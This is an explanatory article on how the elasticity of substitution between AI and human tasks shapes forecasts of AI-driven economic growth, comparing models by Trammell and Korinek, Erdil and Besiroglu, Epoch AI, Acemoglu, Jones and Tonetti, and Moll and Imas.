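# The elasticity of substitution between AI and human labor in forecasts of economic growth

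## What the elasticity measures and why it could limit growth

Forecasts of how artificial intelligence (AI) will affect economic growth vary widely. Near the low end, the economist Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to the growth of total factor productivity (output per unit of all inputs combined) over a decade, as Jones and Tonetti report in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026). Near the high end, Trammell and Korinek's *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2023) cites a forecast by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu. They estimated about a 50 percent chance that growth will become at least ten times faster if machines that match skilled people at all cognitive work arrive this century.

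Explosive growth means growth of about 30 percent a year or more, which is ten times the recent world rate and enough to double the economy every 2.6 years. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) attributes the disagreement between the two groups largely to bottlenecks, also called weak links. These are tasks that people still do and that limit total output because other tasks cannot replace them. How much a bottleneck limits output depends on the elasticity of substitution, which economists usually write as σ (sigma).

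### The definition

The elasticity of substitution between two inputs is the percentage by which buyers change the ratio of the two when their relative price changes by 1 percent. If margarine becomes 1 percent cheaper relative to butter, and a bakery responds by using 3 percent more margarine per kilogram of butter, the elasticity between them is 3. Recipes leave little room to change the ratio of flour to butter, so if flour becomes 1 percent cheaper relative to butter, the bakery may use only 0.2 percent more flour per kilogram of butter, which is an elasticity of 0.2.

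The dividing line is σ = 1, where a fall in one input's price leaves its share of spending unchanged because buyers use enough more of it to offset the lower price. When σ is above 1, that share rises, and economists call the two inputs gross substitutes. When σ is below 1, the share falls even though buyers use more of the input, and the inputs are gross complements. Trammell and Korinek give food as an example of a gross complement to other goods, since people spent a larger part of their incomes on it when it was scarce. Factory goods and handmade goods are gross substitutes, and people spent a larger part of their incomes on factory goods as they became plentiful after the Industrial Revolution. At the extremes, left and right shoes have an elasticity of zero, since nobody wants a different ratio at any price, while perfect substitutes have an infinite elasticity, and buyers take only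 the cheaper one.

If AI work and human work are gross complements, very cheap AI work makes the remaining human work the scarce and valuable part of production. Most of the argument for slow growth is based on this scarcity.

Formulas often replace σ with the substitution parameter ρ (rho), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ. This parameter is negative when σ is below 1, zero when σ equals 1 and positive when σ is above 1. An elasticity of 0.5 corresponds to ρ = −1, and an elasticity of 0.2 to ρ = −4.

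### Three elasticities that share a name

A value of σ means little unless you know which two inputs it relates, and writers on AI and growth use the term for at least three pairs.

One version of this elasticity is between capital and labor in the whole economy, where capital includes machines, buildings and software. Trammell and Korinek put it at no more than 1 today. While it stays there, a shortage of workers eventually limits how much growth can come from adding machines. If AI pushed it above 1, adding machines could sustain growth without more workers or better technology. *Don't write off human labor yet*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, identifies this elasticity as the parameter that will likely settle who is right about the future of human work.

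Another elasticity, used in task-based models, measures how easily more of one task can substitute for less of another. In these models, output comes from many tasks, each done by either people or machines. The elasticity between drafting contracts and negotiating them, for example, is low, because drafting a thousand times as many contracts does not make up for the lack of a negotiator.

The elasticity can be infinite for the remaining pair, an AI and a person doing the same task. If an AI drafts contracts as well as a lawyer, an hour of the lawyer's drafting is interchangeable with the equivalent amount of AI drafting, and a firm buys whichever costs less.

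A model can therefore make AI a perfect substitute for people within each task while the tasks themselves remain complements. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), which links computing power, automation and growth, and Jones and Tonetti's model both have this structure, although the two papers are on opposite sides of the argument about explosive growth. The distinction also matters for interpreting news that an AI has matched human experts on a test of some task. Such a result is evidence that machines can do one more task, but it gives almost no information about how well an abundance of that task makes up for a shortage of others.

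The elasticity between capital and labor depends on the elasticity between tasks, but the two generally differ. Jones and Tonetti show that they would be equal if the set of tasks done by machines never changed. In practice, when machines become cheaper, firms use more of them on the tasks machines already do and also give them tasks that people used to do. The second response raises the ratio of capital to labor further, so the elasticity between capital and labor is higher than the one between tasks. Once machines can do every task, capital and labor become perfect substitutes in the whole economy, however poorly one task replaces another. Estimates of the capital-labor elasticity from today's economy reflect conditions in which machines cannot do every task.

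Tasks can also be sorted into broader groups, each with its own elasticity. *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work* (Kording and Marinescu, 2025) separates an intelligence sector, where AI can expand at the speed of computing, from a physical sector that cannot expand as fast. In the rest of this section, σ means the elasticity between tasks.

### How partial automation puts a ceiling on output

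Task-based models usually combine tasks with a constant-elasticity formula:

T = (∫ T_i^ρ di)^(1/ρ)

Here T_i is the amount of task i that gets done, T is total effective work, and the integral runs over all tasks, which are indexed from 0 to 1. The formula raises each T_i to the power ρ, averages the results, and raises that average to the power 1/ρ. When ρ = 1, T is an ordinary average, so plenty of one task makes up for a lack of another. When ρ is below zero, raising a small amount to the power ρ gives a large number, so the scarcest tasks have the most influence on T. As ρ falls toward minus infinity, T approaches the amount of the scarcest task.

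When σ = 0.5, the formula works like the average speed of a trip made of equally long legs. If a traveler covers half the distance at the old speed and the other half instantly, the trip takes half as long and the average speed doubles, which is the most that speeding up only that half can achieve.

The general limit follows in a few steps. Suppose that people do all tasks at first and spread themselves evenly, with one unit of labor on each task, so that T = 1. Now machines supply unlimited labor to a share f of the tasks, the automated share. Because ρ is negative, an unlimited amount raised to the power ρ is zero, and the automated tasks drop out of the integral. What remains is the share 1 − f of tasks, each still with one unit of labor, so the integral equals 1 − f and

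T = (1 − f)^(1/ρ) = (1 − f)^(−σ/(1−σ)).

This is the ceiling if workers stay in their old tasks and add nothing elsewhere once machines take over. If they all move to the remaining tasks instead, each of those tasks has 1/(1 − f) units of labor, and T is larger by the same factor:

T = (1 − f)^(−1/(1−σ)).

The table gives both ceilings as multiples of the starting level.

| σ between tasks | Automated share f | Ceiling if workers stay | Ceiling if workers move |
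|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 18 |

Output gets close to the ceiling with far less than unlimited machine labor. If σ = 0.5, half the tasks are automated and workers don't switch tasks, ten times as much labor on the automated tasks raises T to 1.82, and a hundred times as much raises it only to 1.98.

Whether workers move matters as much as the elasticity does. At σ = 0.2 and f = 0.9, output rises by 80 percent if workers stay in the automatable tasks and eighteenfold if they all move to the remaining ones. Trammell and Korinek show that it is efficient for everyone to move once each automatable task has at least as much machine labor as each remaining task has human labor. Some workers may lack the skills for the remaining tasks, so the two columns are best read as outer bounds.

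Some of the best-known small estimates in the debate correspond to the case where workers stay in their original tasks. The growth economist Charles Jones observes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that making 17 of a chain's 20 links infinitely strong can have modest effects. With f = 0.85 and σ = 0.2, the formula gives a gain of 60 percent if workers stay, but nearly an elevenfold increase if they move. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a summary of Jones's journal article, cites another of his calculations, in which AI replaces all cognitive labor, which makes up 50 percent of economic inputs, and raises GDP by 19 percent. Jones uses an elasticity of 0.2, according to Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), and at that value the formula for workers who stay gives the same 19 percent. If the displaced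 cognitive workers could move to the other half of the work, the maximum gain would be 140 percent.

The formula treats all tasks as equally important, but real tasks differ, so applying f to real jobs requires weighting each task by its share of costs. AI's ability to do 90 percent of the occupations on a list does not establish that f = 0.9 if the other 10 percent account for a third of the wage bill.

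### Where the ceiling disappears

For any σ below 1, both ceilings rise without limit as f approaches 1. At f = 0.99, they are 100 and 10,000 if σ = 0.5, and about 3 and 316 if σ = 0.2. At f = 1, only the amount of machine labor limits T, and doubling that labor doubles T even when tasks are very poor substitutes. Jones also holds that faster growth requires automating the vast majority of weak links. Two forecasters who agree on σ can therefore still differ enormously about growth if one expects f to reach 1 within 20 years and the other expects it to stall at 0.9.

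The ceiling is also absent when tasks are not gross complements. At σ = 1, ten times as much machine labor on half of the tasks multiplies T by about 3.2, and each further tenfold increase does so again. When σ is above 1, ρ is positive, so the automated tasks no longer drop out of the integral, and their growing contribution eventually far exceeds that of the other tasks. People's tasks still add to output but are no longer essential to it.

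An estimate by Matthew Barnett shows how much projected growth depends on whether the elasticity is above or below 1. Barnett classified about 34 percent of tasks as doable remotely and asked what would happen if AI made the remote workforce a thousand times larger. With an elasticity of 10 between remote and in-person tasks, output rises about 300-fold, according to *Comment on Barnett (2025)*. With an elasticity of 0.5, it rises between 1.5 and 3 times. The 1.5 figure is almost exactly the ceiling for f = 0.34 when workers don't move between tasks, so at that elasticity even a workforce a million times larger would add almost nothing more.

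### A limit on the level is not a limit on the growth rate

The ceilings limit how large T can become but not how fast it gets there, so growth can be very fast for a while even under a low ceiling. A tenfold gain spread over 20 years is about 12 percent a year, several times the growth rate of any rich country today. The same gain over ten years is 26 percent a year. At the other end of the table, a ceiling of 1.2 reached over 20 years adds less than 1 percent a year.

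Growth of 30 percent a year multiplies the starting level by 14 in one decade and by 190 in two. A ceiling of 100 times the starting level therefore allows about 17 years of explosive growth. The ceiling of 18, which corresponds to an elasticity of 0.2, allows 11 years, and a ceiling of 1.8 allows just over two. Bottlenecks rule out explosive growth only if the ceiling is near the bottom of the table or the economy approaches it slowly.

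T also differs from GDP. In *GATE*, output depends on effective work, physical capital and resources in fixed supply, such as land. If effective work enters with an exponent of, for example, 0.6, a tenfold rise in T raises output fourfold at first. Output then rises further only as investment adds factories and equipment, and scarce land can keep it from ever rising the full tenfold.

The calculation so far holds f fixed, but the ceiling rises as machines take over more tasks. Suppose machine labor is abundant, displaced workers keep moving to the remaining human tasks, and machines take over 10 percent of those tasks each year. The ceiling then rises by 23 percent a year at σ = 0.5 and by 14 percent a year at σ = 0.2. If machines take over only 2 percent each year, the ceiling rises by about 4 percent a year at σ = 0.5 and 2.6 percent a year at σ = 0.2.

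## The case that low substitutability does not prevent explosive growth

Those who argue that explosive growth is possible accept that human tasks can limit output. But they think AI might eventually automate all of these tasks, and that even a partly automated economy might have room for years of very fast growth.

### When adding machines is enough

In Trammell and Korinek's analysis, adding machines is enough to speed up growth if capital and labor become gross substitutes in the whole economy. In the simplest case they are perfect substitutes, and output is

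Y = AK + BL

Here K is capital, L is labor, A is the yearly output of a unit of capital, and B is the yearly output of a worker. If people save a fraction s of output and a fraction d of capital wears out each year, capital eventually grows at a rate of about sA − d a year. Reinvestment can therefore sustain growth even if A never rises, while workers' share of income falls toward zero.

But faster growth is not necessarily explosive. If people save 25 percent of output and 5 percent of capital wears out each year, annual growth of 30 percent requires A = 1.4, which means each machine has to produce 1.4 times its own cost every year.

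Full automation leads to the same equation, whatever the elasticity between tasks. Drawing on work by Korinek and Donghyun Suh, Trammell and Korinek add that machines and people can be interchangeable before automation is complete. Suppose machines can do 90 percent of tasks and people can move freely between tasks. As long as there are no more than nine machine workers for each person, people can cover the remaining 10 percent and work can be spread evenly across all tasks. An extra machine then adds as much as an extra person. Effective work can therefore grow tenfold even if the elasticity between tasks is zero. After that, the human tasks begin to limit output unless machines have taken over more of them.

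Natural resources would still be scarce after full automation. Trammell and Korinek put the resource share of income below 5 percent. If the share stayed at 5 percent, as it would with an elasticity of 1 between resources and other inputs, long-run growth would equal the growth rate of technology divided by 0.05. Technology that improves by 1 percent a year would then produce growth of 20 percent a year. If resources and machines were gross complements, resources would eventually limit growth, although Trammell and Korinek doubt this will happen in the foreseeable future.

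They assign no probabilities to these scenarios, and they do not argue that low substitutability rules out explosive growth. In their 2025 revision, they found no sign yet that growth was rising. They expect rising wages to make full automation profitable eventually, provided that machines able to do all human work are possible at some price.

### Labor as something an economy can build

An economy can turn extra output into factories and computers, but not directly into more workers. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, argue that AI able to replace people would remove this difference, because output could then be turned into digital workers too. If doubling both digital workers and equipment doubles output, the economy can reinvest in both and keep their ratio constant, so that neither runs short. The elasticity of substitution between labor and equipment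 describes what happens when that ratio changes, so with a constant ratio it doesn't determine whether growth can continue.

How fast the economy would grow depends on what a digital worker costs. In Erdil and Besiroglu's model without technological progress, growth exceeds 30 percent a year if

c ≤ $150,000 × s^(10/7)

where c is the cost of an AI system that does one person's work and s is the fraction of output saved. They start from an estimate that the human brain performs about 10^15 computations a second. At the hardware prices they used, that much computing cost about $15,000, so saving 20 percent of output would be enough. An average US worker produces more than $100,000 a year, which explains why such a machine would pay for itself so quickly.

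The result is sensitive to the estimate of how much computing it takes to match a person. If it takes ten times as much, c rises to $150,000, and the economy would have to save its entire output. Erdil and Besiroglu consider explosive growth unlikely at that cost, but they note that hardware prices were halving about every 2.5 years, which would offset a tenfold increase in a little over eight years. The calculation leaves out the cost of robots and the effect of enormous demand on chip prices.

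Growth would be even faster if digital workers also did research, because better technology makes every other input more productive. Erdil and Besiroglu use an existing estimate of how quickly new ideas become harder to find. They calculate that growth would keep accelerating as long as doubling all the inputs the economy can build, without improving technology, raises output by more than about 60 percent.

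### The reply to bottlenecks

These arguments assume that AI can replace people in nearly all work. Erdil and Besiroglu also offer an argument, which they consider less robust, for an economy where it cannot. They accept that tasks are gross complements and calculate how much output could still rise if displaced workers moved to the remaining human tasks. With an elasticity of 1/3 between tasks, which they regard as pessimistic, output can rise 8-fold when machines do 75 percent of tasks, 32-fold at 90 percent and 89-fold at 95 percent.

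An eightfold rise is explosive only if it takes less than about eight years. Over a decade, it amounts to 23 percent a year. The three gains also depend on workers changing tasks, and would be only 2-fold, 3.2-fold and 4.5-fold if people stayed in their old ones. Elsewhere in the paper, Erdil and Besiroglu accept that an elasticity of 1/3, with 25 percent of tasks left to people, could plausibly block explosive growth.

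If automation is slow, the argument goes, most of the growth would come near the end of the process. Suppose machines take over 1 percent of the original tasks each year, machine labor is abundant, workers move freely between tasks and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5. The ceiling on effective work then rises by 2 percent in the first year, 4 percent a year when half the tasks remain, 23 percent when a tenth remain and 56 percent when a twentieth remain. The last tasks matter most because all the human labor is concentrated on them and they limit the total.

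A lower elasticity of substitution between tasks delays much of the gain from full automation but does not reduce its eventual size. This argument fails if the last few percent of tasks can never be automated, or if society chooses to keep them for people.

Erdil and Besiroglu also acknowledge that machine labor may not be abundant. If AI adds only nine times the existing human labor on each task, output can rise at most tenfold, even with full automation. They estimated that all the world's computing hardware at the time could run at most 100 million simulated workers, far fewer than the billions of people who work today.

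They consider explosive growth this century about as likely as not (33 to 66 percent, by their definition) if AI that can do most or all work arrives this century. They give a 1 to 10 percent chance that a preference for human-made goods and services would block explosive growth, and a 10 to 33 percent chance that slow automation would. They warn against treating such objections as independent, since several depend on the same low elasticity.

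### From computing power to output

Epoch AI's *GATE* combines these mechanisms in a simulation whose users can change the elasticity between tasks. It works in five steps:

1. Investment in chips and in research on hardware and algorithms increases the available computing power.
2. More computing power raises the automated share f. Over most of the range, each tenfold increase in computing power adds the same number of percentage points to f.
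3. Some of the computing power runs digital workers. On tasks that machines can do, they add one for one to human workers, so T_i = L_i + N_i, where L_i is the number of people on task i and N_i is the number of digital workers. On all other tasks, T_i = L_i.
4. The tasks combine into effective work T through the constant-elasticity formula, with ρ always below zero.
5. Effective work combines with capital to produce output, Y = A × T^0.65 × K^0.35, where A is a constant level of technology. The simulation then divides output between consumption and new investment, and the cycle repeats.

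The last formula gives the default setting, which omits land and other fixed resources. It also sets the elasticity between effective work and capital to 1, so a shortage of either slows growth but does not cap it.

The default value of ρ between tasks is −0.65, an elasticity of about 0.61. Users can choose values from −5 to −0.2, or elasticities of 0.17 to 0.83. The default comes from a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many studies, in which Knoblach and co-authors put the elasticity between capital and labor in the US economy at 0.45 to 0.87. Averaging the corresponding values of ρ gives about −0.69, close to Epoch's default.

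A more important problem is that the meta-analysis covers the elasticity between capital and labor, which is generally higher than the elasticity between tasks. The default may therefore overstate how easily tasks substitute for one another.

Users can choose values that describe very different economies. The table shows the most that effective work can grow, as a multiple of its starting level, when machine labor is unlimited and workers stay in their original tasks.

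| ρ | σ between tasks | One-third of tasks automated | 40 percent automated | 90 percent automated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 7.6 | 12.9 | 100,000 |
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 2.25 | 2.8 | 100 |
| −0.65 | 0.61 | 1.9 | 2.2 | 35 |
| −5 | 0.17 | 1.08 | 1.11 | 1.6 |

Epoch's researchers give the figure of 2.25 as an example in the paper. With ρ = −0.5 and two-thirds of tasks still limited by human labor, effective work is (2/3)^(1/−0.5) = 2.25 times its starting level. Output rises less at first, by a factor of 2.25^0.65, or about 1.7, if capital stays fixed. It approaches 2.25 times its starting level only as investment expands the capital stock in proportion to output.

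### How fast the simulated economy grows

*AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) reports that growth in its default simulation can exceed 20 percent a year when machines can do only 30 percent of tasks. Growth above 30 percent requires roughly 50 to 70 percent of tasks to be automated. Potlogea and Ho do not believe the default timing, which includes growth of 23 percent in 2027, a result they call extremely unlikely.

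They therefore ran a slower version with three changes. Investors see only a tenth of the effect of research spending and initially give a 50 percent chance that automation will stop at 30 percent of tasks, and displaced workers never move to other tasks. Even then, growth is 12 percent a year when machines can do 40 percent of tasks, about as fast as the East Asian economies grew at their peak in the twentieth century. Growth becomes explosive around full automation.

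This slower version keeps the default elasticity of 0.61 between tasks, so it does not test whether growth would still be rapid at a much lower one. At an elasticity of 0.17, if workers did not move to other tasks, automating the first 40 percent of tasks could raise effective work by 11 percent in total, which is less than one year's growth at 12 percent.

Potlogea and Ho report that much stronger bottlenecks usually do not prevent large accelerations within the first five simulated years. This is partly because workers in the simulations can move freely by default. Automating the same 40 percent at an elasticity of 0.17 could then raise effective work by 85 percent, enough for about 13 percent growth a year over five years. Growth from partial automation is therefore most vulnerable when elasticity is low and workers cannot move.

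The test of investor doubt in *GATE* is also limited. Doubt slows early investment, but the test does not show what would happen if automation actually stopped. Investors discard the possibility that automation will stop at 30 percent as soon as it passes that level, and by 40 percent they know that full automation is coming.

### What the simulation leaves out

Epoch's researchers consider free movement of workers a relatively aggressive assumption and no movement an extremely conservative one. They did not model retraining or job searches, which would put the outcome somewhere in between. According to their launch post for *GATE*, the model also assumes that every task becomes automatable with enough computing power and innovation, and that AI can replace people in physical work without robots. The set of tasks is fixed, so people never gain new ones as machines take over old ones. Each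 of these simplifications tends to make rapid growth easier to reach.

However, the simulation omits an important source of growth. AI improves chips and algorithms, but it doesn't automate research in the rest of the economy, and total factor productivity stays constant. Epoch's researchers left general research out partly because including it would often produce unlimited growth, which their method cannot handle.

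The economist Ben Golub, who reviewed the work for Epoch AI, praised its treatment of computing and bottlenecks but called the constant ρ a significant limitation. AI that now makes experienced workers more productive might later replace or supervise them, so how strongly human and machine work complement each other could change during the simulated period. Golub warned that many of the qualitative results might not hold if ρ changed over time or differed greatly across the economy. He also questioned the idea of accumulating labor, since firms accumulate algorithms and specialized equipment that they can switch on and off.

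Actual investment provides a rough check on the simulation. Potlogea and Ho report that optimal AI investment for 2025 in the simulation was $25 trillion, 50 times the $500 billion commitment to OpenAI's Stargate data center project. Adding investor doubt and weaker research incentives lowers the initial level only from 24 percent of world output to about 15 percent. They suggest the world may be investing too little, but accept that investors may see important obstacles that the simulation omits.

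Epoch AI says the results depend on the chosen assumptions and are not its own forecasts, and it considers the broad patterns more reliable than the numbers. Potlogea and Ho likewise argue against being nearly certain either way.

Erdil, who helped create the simulation and now works at Google DeepMind, expects full automation later than some other AI researchers do. He gave a median date of 2040 in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a November 2026 debate hosted by Patel (2026). He put the chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029 at around 20 percent. If full automation does arrive in 2040, the speed of growth afterward will still depend on how cheaply the economy can build digital workers, robots and the equipment they need.

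## The case that remaining human tasks hold growth down

Some economists expect modest growth from AI for reasons other than low substitutability between tasks. Acemoglu's estimate is low because he expects firms to hand few tasks to AI within ten years, and a different elasticity would hardly change it. The elasticity matters much more to economists who expect AI to take over a large share of work but still doubt that growth will be explosive.

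### Acemoglu's estimate and Hulten's theorem

In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), Acemoglu estimates that AI will raise TFP by about 0.66 percent in total over ten years. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, an online calculator, shows the four numbers behind the estimate:

0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535 = 0.0066

Tasks that AI could affect make up 20 percent of GDP. Firms would find it profitable to automate 23 percent of those tasks and would save 27 percent of the labor cost on the tasks they automated. Multiplying that saving by labor's share of the value these tasks produce converts it into a saving on total cost.

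The multiplication rests on Hulten's theorem, which Charles Hulten published in 1978. When one activity in an efficient economy becomes slightly cheaper, TFP rises by that activity's share of total spending times the percentage saving. If deliveries account for 5 percent of spending and become 10 percent cheaper, TFP rises by about 0.5 percent.

Buyers will also change how many deliveries they use, and σ determines by how much. But they had already chosen the best mix at the old prices, so a small shift in the mix gains them almost nothing more, and σ has almost no effect on the total gain when the change is small.

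The elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) has little effect on Acemoglu's estimate because the change he models is small. With his inputs, the affected work accounts for about 2.5 percent of total costs. The full constant-elasticity formula gives a gain of 0.69 percent if σ is 0.2 and 0.91 percent if it is 2. Even if tasks substitute easily for one another, AI would add less than 0.1 percentage points to annual growth.

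Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same formula in 2024 and got 6.8 percent over ten years, about ten times Acemoglu's result. They assumed that AI could affect 60 percent of GDP, that firms would profit from automating half of that, and that the saving would be 40 percent. Their larger share of automated tasks multiplies Acemoglu's result by 6.5, and their larger saving multiplies it by 1.5. The two forecasts therefore differ mainly in how much work AI takes on within a decade.

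The Stone Center still listed Acemoglu's 2024 inputs in November 2026, although AI had improved greatly by then. The evidence on productivity has not yet contradicted him. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, judge that AI's effect on aggregate productivity growth has been small so far and that most firms use AI lightly or not at all. Because use is light, much of any gain may still be ahead, so the early figures fit either a small eventual effect or a larger one that is slow to arrive. The formula also counts only savings on existing tasks and leaves out the faster research that drives growth in the more optimistic models.

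### How cheap tasks lose their share of spending

Hulten's theorem also helps explain why σ matters for large changes. At any moment, the gain from cheaper machine work is proportional to machine work's share of spending, and σ determines how that share changes as the price keeps falling.

Suppose one group of tasks accounts for half of all spending, and AI makes it a hundred times cheaper relative to all other tasks. If σ between the two groups is 0.5, buyers' use of the cheaper group relative to the other rises by a factor of 100^0.5, or ten. Because they buy ten times as much at a hundredth of the price, in relative terms, they now spend a tenth as much on the cheaper group as on the other. The cheaper group's share of spending falls from 50 percent to 1/11, or about 9 percent.

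As the share of spending on tasks done by AI falls, growth slows even if AI keeps improving at the same speed. When these tasks account for half of all spending, a 20 percent fall in their price saves the economy about 10 percent of its spending. When they account for 9 percent, the same price cut saves less than 2 percent.

The table repeats the calculation for other elasticities. The last column assumes that people and equipment move to wherever they are most useful.

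| σ between the two groups | Cheap group's final share of spending | Output as a multiple of its starting level |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2 percent | 2.3 |
| 0.5 | 9 percent | 3.3 |
| 1 | 50 percent | 10 |
| 1.5 | 91 percent | 30 |

The gain from automating a task also depends on the task's initial share of the economy. Software makes up about 2 percent of the US economy, and Jones calculates that an infinite amount of it would make the country only about 2 percent richer.

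Economists call this pattern Baumol's cost disease, which William Baumol described in 1967. Farming and manufacturing became much more productive and their shares of GDP fell, while the share of many slowly improving services rose. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones combined this pattern with automation and concluded that growth may depend on "what is essential and yet hard to improve."

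In a model by Joseph Zeira, the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is 1, and output per person grows at g/(1 − α), where g is the growth rate of technology and α is the weight of automated tasks in production. If technology improves by 1 percent a year, raising α from one-third to two-thirds doubles growth from 1.5 to 3 percent. The model also implies that capital's share of income should rise with automation. But for most of the twentieth century, both growth and the capital share were roughly constant even though automation continued.

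Aghion and colleagues could reproduce steady growth and a stable capital share by modeling tasks as gross complements. Each newly automated task raises capital's share of income, while the falling cost of machine work lowers it. When the two effects balance, capital's share can stay well below 100 percent even if machines do nearly every task. The same mechanism can prevent explosive growth when AI automates research, as long as some research tasks still need people.

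### Measuring past automation

Jones and Tonetti tried to measure these forces in US data. In their model, a firm gives a task to machines once they become as cheap as workers, so the switch itself saves nothing at first. The benefit comes later, because machines then improve faster than people would have:

TFP growth = b + s × m

Here b is the improvement that would happen anyway, including people getting better at their tasks; s is capital's share of income; and m is how much faster machines improve than people. For US private business since 1950, b is at most −0.1 percent a year, s is 0.35 and m is at least 3.6 percentage points a year. These values give TFP growth of about 1.2 percent a year. In all six sectors that Jones and Tonetti studied, machines improved at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people.

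They also calculated that if firms had automated no additional tasks after 1950, at least 87 percent of TFP growth would have disappeared. Machines would have kept improving, but spending on their tasks would have shrunk almost to nothing. On this account, past growth came as much from moving work to machines as from improving them.

However, these numbers depend heavily on an unusual measurement. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list the tasks in each sector and judge how far firms had automated them in different years. If the true rate of automation was half of ChatGPT's estimate, the lower limit on m for private business falls from 3.6 points to 0.1. In their January 2026 draft, they called this measurement the key weak link in their results and attributed essentially all TFP growth since 1950 to increasing automation. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary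 of Jones and Tonetti's February talk, instead attributes around half of past economic growth to automation.

Jones and Tonetti set the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) at 0.3 in the March draft. They cite estimates of 0.3 to 0.7 for the elasticity between capital and labor, which should be higher than the elasticity between tasks. They also note that the share of income going to owners of computers fell from about 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3.0 percent even as computing power grew enormously, as expected if the elasticity is below 1.

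### Projecting automation forward

The second half of their paper uses this history to project future growth. Research produces ideas, ideas improve machines, and better machines take over more tasks in both production and research. The resulting growth pays for more research, so growth speeds up, though the remaining human tasks slow the process.

Jones and Tonetti released the paper as a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper in November 2026, after several drafts with different figures. In the January draft, if AI continues the historical pattern, output is 4 percent above its previous trend by 2040 and 19 percent above it by 2060. The corresponding figures were 3 and 13 percent in the March draft, and 4 and 15 percent in a talk Jones gave in May. In the March draft, annual growth reaches only 2.5 percent by 2075.

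In a faster scenario, machines throughout the economy improve as quickly as they did in the computer industry. Growth approaches 10 percent a year by 2040 in the March draft and reaches 13 percent in the May talk. Unless people must always do some essential tasks, income in the March draft becomes infinite before 2060, which is how the model represents explosive growth. The scenario starts with growth of 4.2 percent in 2020, about twice the historical rate, so its dates are too early.

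Both scenarios use the same elasticity between tasks. The large difference between them therefore comes from how fast machines improve and take over work.

The elasticity affects whether growth eventually explodes. Jones and Tonetti summarize the feedback between ideas and automation in one number, Φ (phi). If Φ is above 1, growth explodes; if it is below 1, growth settles at Φn/(1 − Φ), where n is population growth. In their historical scenario, Φ is 0.95 and the population grows 1 percent a year, so growth would eventually settle at 19 percent a year, after a very long transition.

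An approximation in the paper relates this number to the elasticity:

Φ ≈ (0.5 + x/(1 − σ))/3

The variable x is the percentage of remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. With x = 1.7 and σ = 0.3, Φ is about 1. If σ were 0.5 and nothing else changed, Φ would be 1.3, and growth would eventually explode even at the historical pace of automation. If σ were 0.2, Φ would be about 0.9. The long-run result is therefore very sensitive to the elasticity σ, which Jones and Tonetti assume rather than estimate.

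Jones wrote in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* in summer 2026 that growth could exceed 5 percent a year if AI eventually automates nearly all of the economy's weak links. He expects bottlenecks to slow AI's effects but not to eliminate those effects over several decades. He has been on leave from Stanford since June 30, 2026, to work at the AI company Anthropic, which approached him after he had finished the article.

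### Whether AI will leave the same bottlenecks

Past machines took over particular tasks, and workers moved to tasks that machines could not do. AI may be able to learn those tasks too. Bayesian Investor argues that AI broke with the past when it began to transfer learning from one task to another. The data behind Jones and Tonetti's model end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from this change. Bayesian Investor expects robots to match typical workers by around the end of this decade and growth to reach at least 30 percent by 2040. By then the remaining bottlenecks would mostly be things like energy, and σ between human and machine tasks would no longer matter.

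Jones and Tonetti designed the computer-industry scenario to represent a break with the past, and the explosion still takes decades. But the computer industry automated only about 4 percent of its remaining human tasks each year, which leaves half of them after 17 years. A machine able to do nearly all work by 2030 would require much faster automation. Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep some tasks for at least several decades, such as running a kindergarten class, rewiring a renovated building or caring for a confused dementia patient at night. Jones also notes that self-driving cars are still spreading more than 20 years after a successful desert race in 2005. This disagreement is about how quickly f approaches 1, not about σ.

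Coey also objects that bottlenecks attract effort to remove them. In the spending example with σ = 0.5, the tasks that AI has not made cheaper end up with 91 percent of spending, so making them 1 percent cheaper is worth ten times as much as making the other tasks 1 percent cheaper. Jones and Tonetti's model includes part of this incentive, since rising wages lead firms to automate sooner. But researchers in the model cannot target the bottlenecks, because new ideas improve machines at all tasks in fixed proportions.

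High wages have always encouraged inventors to automate expensive work, yet by Jones and Tonetti's measure, the share of remaining tasks automated each year has stayed near 2 percent since 1950. For automation to speed up substantially, the incentive would have to become much stronger, or AI would have to make inventors much better at responding to it. Coey thinks AI may well do the latter, but concedes that such changes are far easier to suggest than to model.

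### Moll and Imas on the next 15 years

The economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas accept that an explosion in AI capabilities has already begun, but in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026) they consider growth above 10 percent extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They regard 4 to 5 percent as a more reasonable baseline, though they stress that this is not a forecast.

They agree that standard growth theory allows explosive growth, and that a textbook model can produce it once machines replace labor. But they argue that double-digit growth requires several things together. Automation has to spread quickly through the whole economy, and AI has to speed up research enough to make technology grow explosively. Firms also have to invest and find buyers for the extra output, and AI-driven cyberattacks must not destroy much of the value of that output.

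Faster growth also requires people to keep spending heavily on what AI makes cheap, and this is the condition that depends most directly on σ. Moll and Imas expect spending to shift instead toward messy jobs that AI can only partly do, services that people value because a person provides them, and goods that need scarce physical inputs.

Moll and Imas recommend estimating how rich a country will be before guessing its growth rate. An economy that doubles in 15 years grows by only 4.7 percent a year. Growth of 16.6 percent would make it ten times as large in 15 years and a hundred times as large in 30. They think most people would predict much slower growth if they first estimated how rich the country will be.

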